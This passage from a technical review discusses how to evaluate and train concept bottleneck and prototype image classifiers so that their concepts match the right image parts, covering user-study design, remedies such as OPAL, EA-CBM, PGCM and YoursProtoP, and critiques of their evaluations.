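- **Include wrong predictions.** Report how often people believe correct and wrong ones separately, and subtract one from the other. A single accuracy figure can hide a tendency to say yes to everything.
- **Check that participants understand the task, but choose the test items carefully.** Davoodi and colleagues admitted only workers who got all seven practice items right, and placed two items with known answers in every set of ten. This removes careless workers. If the practice items are matters of taste, though, it also selects people who share the researchers' taste.
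- **Keep the task short.** In the ProtoPNet distinction task, workers had up to 40 pairs of patches to rate for each of four photographs. Sessions lasted 13.6 minutes on average, which left about five seconds per pair.
- **Have several people judge each item and report how far they agree.** If agreement is low, the concept may be unclear or the question may be, and trying the same question on obvious cases helps to tell which.
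- **Recruit the people who will use the model.** Mechanical Turk workers can judge whether a patch shows a beak. They can't judge whether a patch of a mammogram shows the irregular margin of a mass, and a radiologist might also notice mismatches that a layperson would accept.

The number of concepts usually matters more than the number of people. Suppose a study can afford 750 yes-or-no judgements, and that judgements of the same concept have a correlation of 0.3. With m people per concept, the judgements are worth only as much as

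750 / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.3)

independent ones. If 15 people judge each of 50 concepts, that is about 144, and a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of eight points. If three people judge each of 250 concepts, it is about 469, and the margin falls to 4.5 points. The calculation leaves out the correlation between one person's answers, so the real margins would be somewhat wider.

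## Training models for better-aligned concepts

Ordinary training rewards these models for naming the right species and, in a CBM, for matching the concept labels. Neither goal requires a "striped back" score to depend on the bird's back, or a prototype to stay on one object part. Instance-level labels, small image patches and hard bottlenecks, described in earlier sections, each remove some shortcuts. Researchers have also redesigned the networks, added region labels to training and asked users to correct finished models.

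An improvement on a measure is stronger evidence that a remedy works if the model was not trained on that measure. For example, a model trained to put its heatmap on the beak will naturally do better on a test of whether the heatmap is on the beak.

### Keeping prototypes in place without part labels

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the consistency score, also built a network with more consistent prototypes. It adds two components to a revised ProtoPNet.

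Shallow-deep feature alignment is for networks whose deep layers no longer line up with the photograph. Cells in an early layer still do, because each depends on a small area. For one early and one deep layer, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity s between every pair of grid cells i and j, and add a term to the loss:

alignment loss = average over all pairs of max(0, |s_deep(i, j) − s_early(i, j)| − 0.1)

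If a wing and a branch have dissimilar features in the early layer, the deep layer has to keep them about as dissimilar.

Score aggregation deals with the conflict described earlier, in which ProtoPNet's training penalises a prototype for matching a part that looks almost the same in another species. Huang and colleagues replace the final linear layer with a weighted average, so that each species' score depends only on its own ten prototypes. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

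The table shows the results on CUB with the image network ResNet-34, in percent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| With score aggregation | 67.5 | 69.9 | 83.6 |
| With feature alignment as well | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Feature alignment and score aggregation raised consistency from 52.9 to 70.6 percent, but the revision of ProtoPNet had already added 38 points. The revised model uses a different similarity measure, a loss that makes the prototypes of one species differ from each other, and new training settings. Score aggregation contributed more than feature alignment with four of the five image networks.

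Neither component uses part labels, and the consistency score isn't part of the loss, so the gain is fairly good evidence. But Huang and colleagues designed the score and the network together and may have favoured settings that scored well, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

OPAL, a network by Carretero and colleagues, is designed to keep several prototypes of a species from matching the same spot, a failure that the consistency score doesn't detect. It has five channels per species, or 1,000 for CUB, and each channel acts as a prototype. At every grid cell, the 1,000 values must sum to 1, so two channels can't both have values near 1 in the same place. OPAL takes each channel's highest value, rescales the resulting vector to unit length and chooses the species with the closest reference vector. Each species' reference vector has equal values in its own five positions and zeros elsewhere.

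Because the reference vector has equal values, the cosine similarity is higher when evidence comes from several places. If all the evidence is for one species and is spread evenly over its five channels, the similarity is 1. If the evidence is all in one channel, the similarity is only about 0.45 (1/√5).

Carretero and colleagues measure collapse on a scale from 0, when a species' five peaks are in different cells, to 100 percent, when they share one cell. On CUB, competition between the channels reduced collapse from 77.3 to 1.7 percent. The design almost guarantees this reduction, and five peaks in neighbouring cells on one bird's head would also score 0. Consistency is a more independent measure because OPAL trains only on species labels. The two components that raised consistency by 10 points were this competition and keeping each channel's highest value. With ten channels per species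 instead of five, a few channels began to match the background.

### Training concept scores with region labels

Yan and colleagues target concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the image. Their Evidence-Aligned CBM (EA-CBM) computes a value for each concept in every cell of a 16 by 16 grid, and the concept score is the average of these 256 values. Besides the usual concept and species losses, training uses three losses that need region labels:

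- **Matching** averages the image features inside the labelled region. For a red crown, this average should fit the weights for "red crown" better than the weights for any other concept.
- **Grounding** pushes the concept's values up inside the region and down outside it. The two areas count equally, however small the region is.
- **Perturbation** blurs the region and, separately, other areas of similar size on the same object. The score should fall for the concept's own region and hardly change for the others.

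Once trained, the model needs only the photograph.

The main measure is the trustworthiness score, the share of cases in which a window around the heatmap's peak touches the right part. EA-CBM scored between 83 and 99.9 percent on six datasets, 9 to 42 percentage points above the best of twelve existing CBMs on each. For regions covering less than 1 percent of the image, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 52 percent for three of the other models.

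This measure is very close to the training target. EA-CBM's heatmap shows the positive part of a concept's grid values, apart from a constant, and the grounding loss acts directly on those values. The high scores therefore show that the model learned to place its heatmaps well on new photographs, but not that its concepts improved in other ways.

A few region labels are enough for this. Yan and colleagues kept all the concept labels but gave the model region labels for only some of its training images. MonuMAI, one of the datasets they used, contains photographs of buildings with labelled architectural elements such as arches. The table gives trustworthiness scores in percent.

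| Dataset | No region labels | 5% of images | 25% of images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 17.8 | 81.7 (200 images) | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Pascal-Part | 35.6 | 86.1 (260 images) | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 49.2 | 78.1 (53 images) | 89.2 | 91.3 |

For CUB, 5 percent is 200 photographs, about one per species. Reducing the number of concept labels does more harm. When concept labels were also limited to those 200 photographs, the trustworthiness score was still 85.5 percent. But mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks images with the concept above images without it, fell from 32.0 to 23.0 percent on CUB and from 81.5 to 47.2 percent on MonuMAI. A few labelled regions can therefore be enough to place the heatmap correctly, but recognising the concept takes many more examples.

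### Defining a concept by its examples

Even a well-grounded CBM gives users only a word and a number. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, wanted users to be able to see what the model means by the word. Their model (PGCM) combines a CBM with prototypes and makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A segmenter cuts the photograph into parts. On a face, these are the hair, skin, lips and nose.
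2. The model compares each part with all its prototypes and converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a list of concept probabilities. The weighted average of these lists gives the concept probabilities for the part.
4. The model rounds each probability to "present" or "absent" and predicts the class from the results.

Users can inspect all the prototypes in a concept alignment table, where each row has a picture and its concepts. The rows below come from two models, one trained on faces and the other on handwritten digits.

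| Prototype's picture | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Some hair | bangs, blond hair, wavy hair |
| Some facial skin | heavy makeup, no beard, pale skin |
| A handwritten 8 | digit 8 |

The table also defines each concept. If "blond hair" appears in only two rows, with pictures x₁ and x₂, the definition is

blond hair = (looks like x₁) or (looks like x₂)

Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest part of a training image and from then on computes the prototype's vector from that part. The vector therefore can't encode anything missing from that part, but it could still encode details that people overlook, such as the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

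A user checks a row by deciding whether its picture shows the listed concepts. If a row shows a handwritten 3 but lists "digit 1", the user can correct the label or delete the row. If the table lacks a good example of a concept, the user can add a picture, and the model computes the picture's vector and concepts.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested such corrections by mislabelling 30 percent of the 3s as 1s and 30 percent of the 4s as 8s in the training data. Correcting the bad rows raised concept accuracy on a correctly labelled test set from 92.8 to 97.8 percent, and deleting them raised it from 92.9 to 96.9 percent. These mistakes are easy to spot because the digits look so different. The researchers ran no user study, so it is unclear whether people would find subtler mistakes in the face model's 120 rows.

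PGCM was about as accurate as a plain CBM on digits and birds. On faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the CBM, and its class accuracy was one percentage point lower.

The bird result provides little evidence about parts, however, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each CUB photograph as a single part. Each row therefore stands for a whole bird, and "striped back" means "looks like one of these birds". A model that recognises only the species would fit this definition. The CUB version also worked with feature vectors from another network, so it learned to reconstruct those vectors rather than the photographs.

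Yan and colleagues later adapted PGCM to another image network and gave it part regions on CUB. In 83.7 percent of cases, covering a concept's own part lowered its score more than covering other areas of about the same size on the bird, compared with 67.7 percent for a CEM. PGCM is not trained to improve this measure, so the result is good evidence that cutting out the parts helps. But this version named only 66.0 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for the CEM.

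### Letting users split a prototype

*Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, a method that targets prototypes that mix two visual features, such as a bird's head and its wing. It starts from a trained PIP-Net and looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form separate groups, where all the patches in a group are similar to one another. It then ranks these prototypes by how different their two largest groups are and shows users the ten with the greatest difference.

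A user first decides whether the prototype is consistent. If it isn't, the user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP then copies the prototype and trains only the two copies, so that one responds to the A patches and the other to the B patches. Finally, it briefly retrains their weights in the classifier.

The study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets.

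| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| New prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on patch labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Average time in minutes | 6.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The 91.7 percent figure applies only to the ten prototypes that looked most mixed, so it isn't an estimate for the whole network. It does show that the selection method finds prototypes that people consider inconsistent.

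The second row probably overstates the benefit. Participants compared the old patches with the new ones after they read in the question that the new group came from their own classification, and they may have favoured it for that reason. A better study would hide which group was new and include some prototypes split at random.

Part purity is a check without this bias, because YoursProtoP doesn't train on CUB's part labels. When the selection method chose the A and B patches itself, the purity of the ten prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, with no loss of species accuracy. A purity of 0.84 is fairly high for prototypes that people nearly always called inconsistent. Participants may have objected to differences in colour or pattern on the same body part, which purity doesn't measure.

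Class accuracy on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, fell as the number of prototype splits grew. On the pet photographs, users often disagreed about how to label the patches, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two features.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares the drawbacks of the remedies. Each accuracy change is relative to a similar model without the remedy, and that model differs between rows, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable.

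| Remedy | Extra annotation | Change in class accuracy | Outside segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation and alignment | none | +1.7 points on CUB | no |
| OPAL | none | +1.4 points on CUB | no |
| EA-CBM | concept labels, and regions for at least 5% of images | −0.3 points on CUB | no |
| PGCM | concept labels, and part outlines if available | −1.0 point on faces, −0.2 on CUB | yes, except on CUB |
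| YoursProtoP | about 120 user decisions for ten prototypes on CUB | none on CUB, a loss on FunnyBirds | no |

EA-CBM lost little accuracy with a large vision transformer, but with a ResNet-50 it identified only 54.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 67.1 percent for a linear classifier on the same network's features. Yan and colleagues don't report a ResNet-50 version without the region losses, so the region losses may not be the cause of this gap.

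A segmenter can save annotation work but adds its own errors. *ProtoMask* (2025) built prototypes from the output of two segmentation methods. With either method, its consistency was the lowest of the networks compared, probably because the segmenters divided images of the same class differently. A network can also discover parts by itself, as in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026). Its parts were the most consistent and stable in the comparison, although PDiscoFormer's parts agreed slightly better with CUB's part points.

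### Why one measure can improve alone

Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM with every combination of its three region losses. The CUB results below, in percent, show what each loss changes. "Own part matters more" is the share of cases in which covering the concept's own part lowers the concept's score more than covering other areas on the bird does.

| Region losses used | Peak near the part | Own part matters more | Mean average precision |
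|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 | 32.8 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 32.1 |
| Perturbation only | 23.5 | 95.2 | 32.9 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 32.0 |

Matching and grounding moved nearly all the peaks to the right part, but the scores depended on that part no more selectively than before. Perturbation alone made the scores depend more selectively on the right part but did not move the peaks there. A peak's location can differ from the part its score depends on because a grid cell can hold information from elsewhere in the image. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues left the image network unchanged and trained only the concept weights and the classifier. Even so, 95.5 percent of the peaks were near the right part, so the peaks can move without any change in the information the features contain.

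A concept's score can also depend on the right part even when its peak is poorly placed. On FunnyBirds, EA-CBM without any region losses had only 33.2 percent of its peaks near the part, but covering the concept's own part had the larger effect in 92.9 percent of cases. The dataset has exact concept labels, and its training images include birds with missing parts. Such training data may make region labels much less necessary.

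Mean average precision hardly changed in any of the CUB versions. They all trained on the same concept labels, and the region losses evidently added little to what the model could learn from those labels. The region losses also don't limit leakage, since the classifier still receives continuous scores.

Prototype networks can also improve on one measure but not another. When the rest of the image changed, the similarity and rank of a prototype changed less in the *ProtoQuant* (2026) network than in earlier ones. But the location of its patches was only about as stable as in other networks, which *ProtoQuant* attributes to inaccurate methods of drawing the patches.

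Showing whether a remedy improved the concepts themselves requires a test that was not used in training or in choosing settings. For EA-CBM, the heatmap and covering tests are both too similar to its training losses. Swapping one attribute, as in SUB, would be a better test, because even when a score depends on the crown, the model may be using the crown to recognise the species.

A tester could train the same CBM with and without the region losses and fix all settings before running both versions on SUB. The version with region losses should predict the new attribute more often and the old one less often. The tester should also run both versions on unaltered generated birds as a control.

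Prototypes have no names to test this way, but people can write down what they think each one shows before seeing any results. The earlier tests for names given after training then work for these descriptions too.
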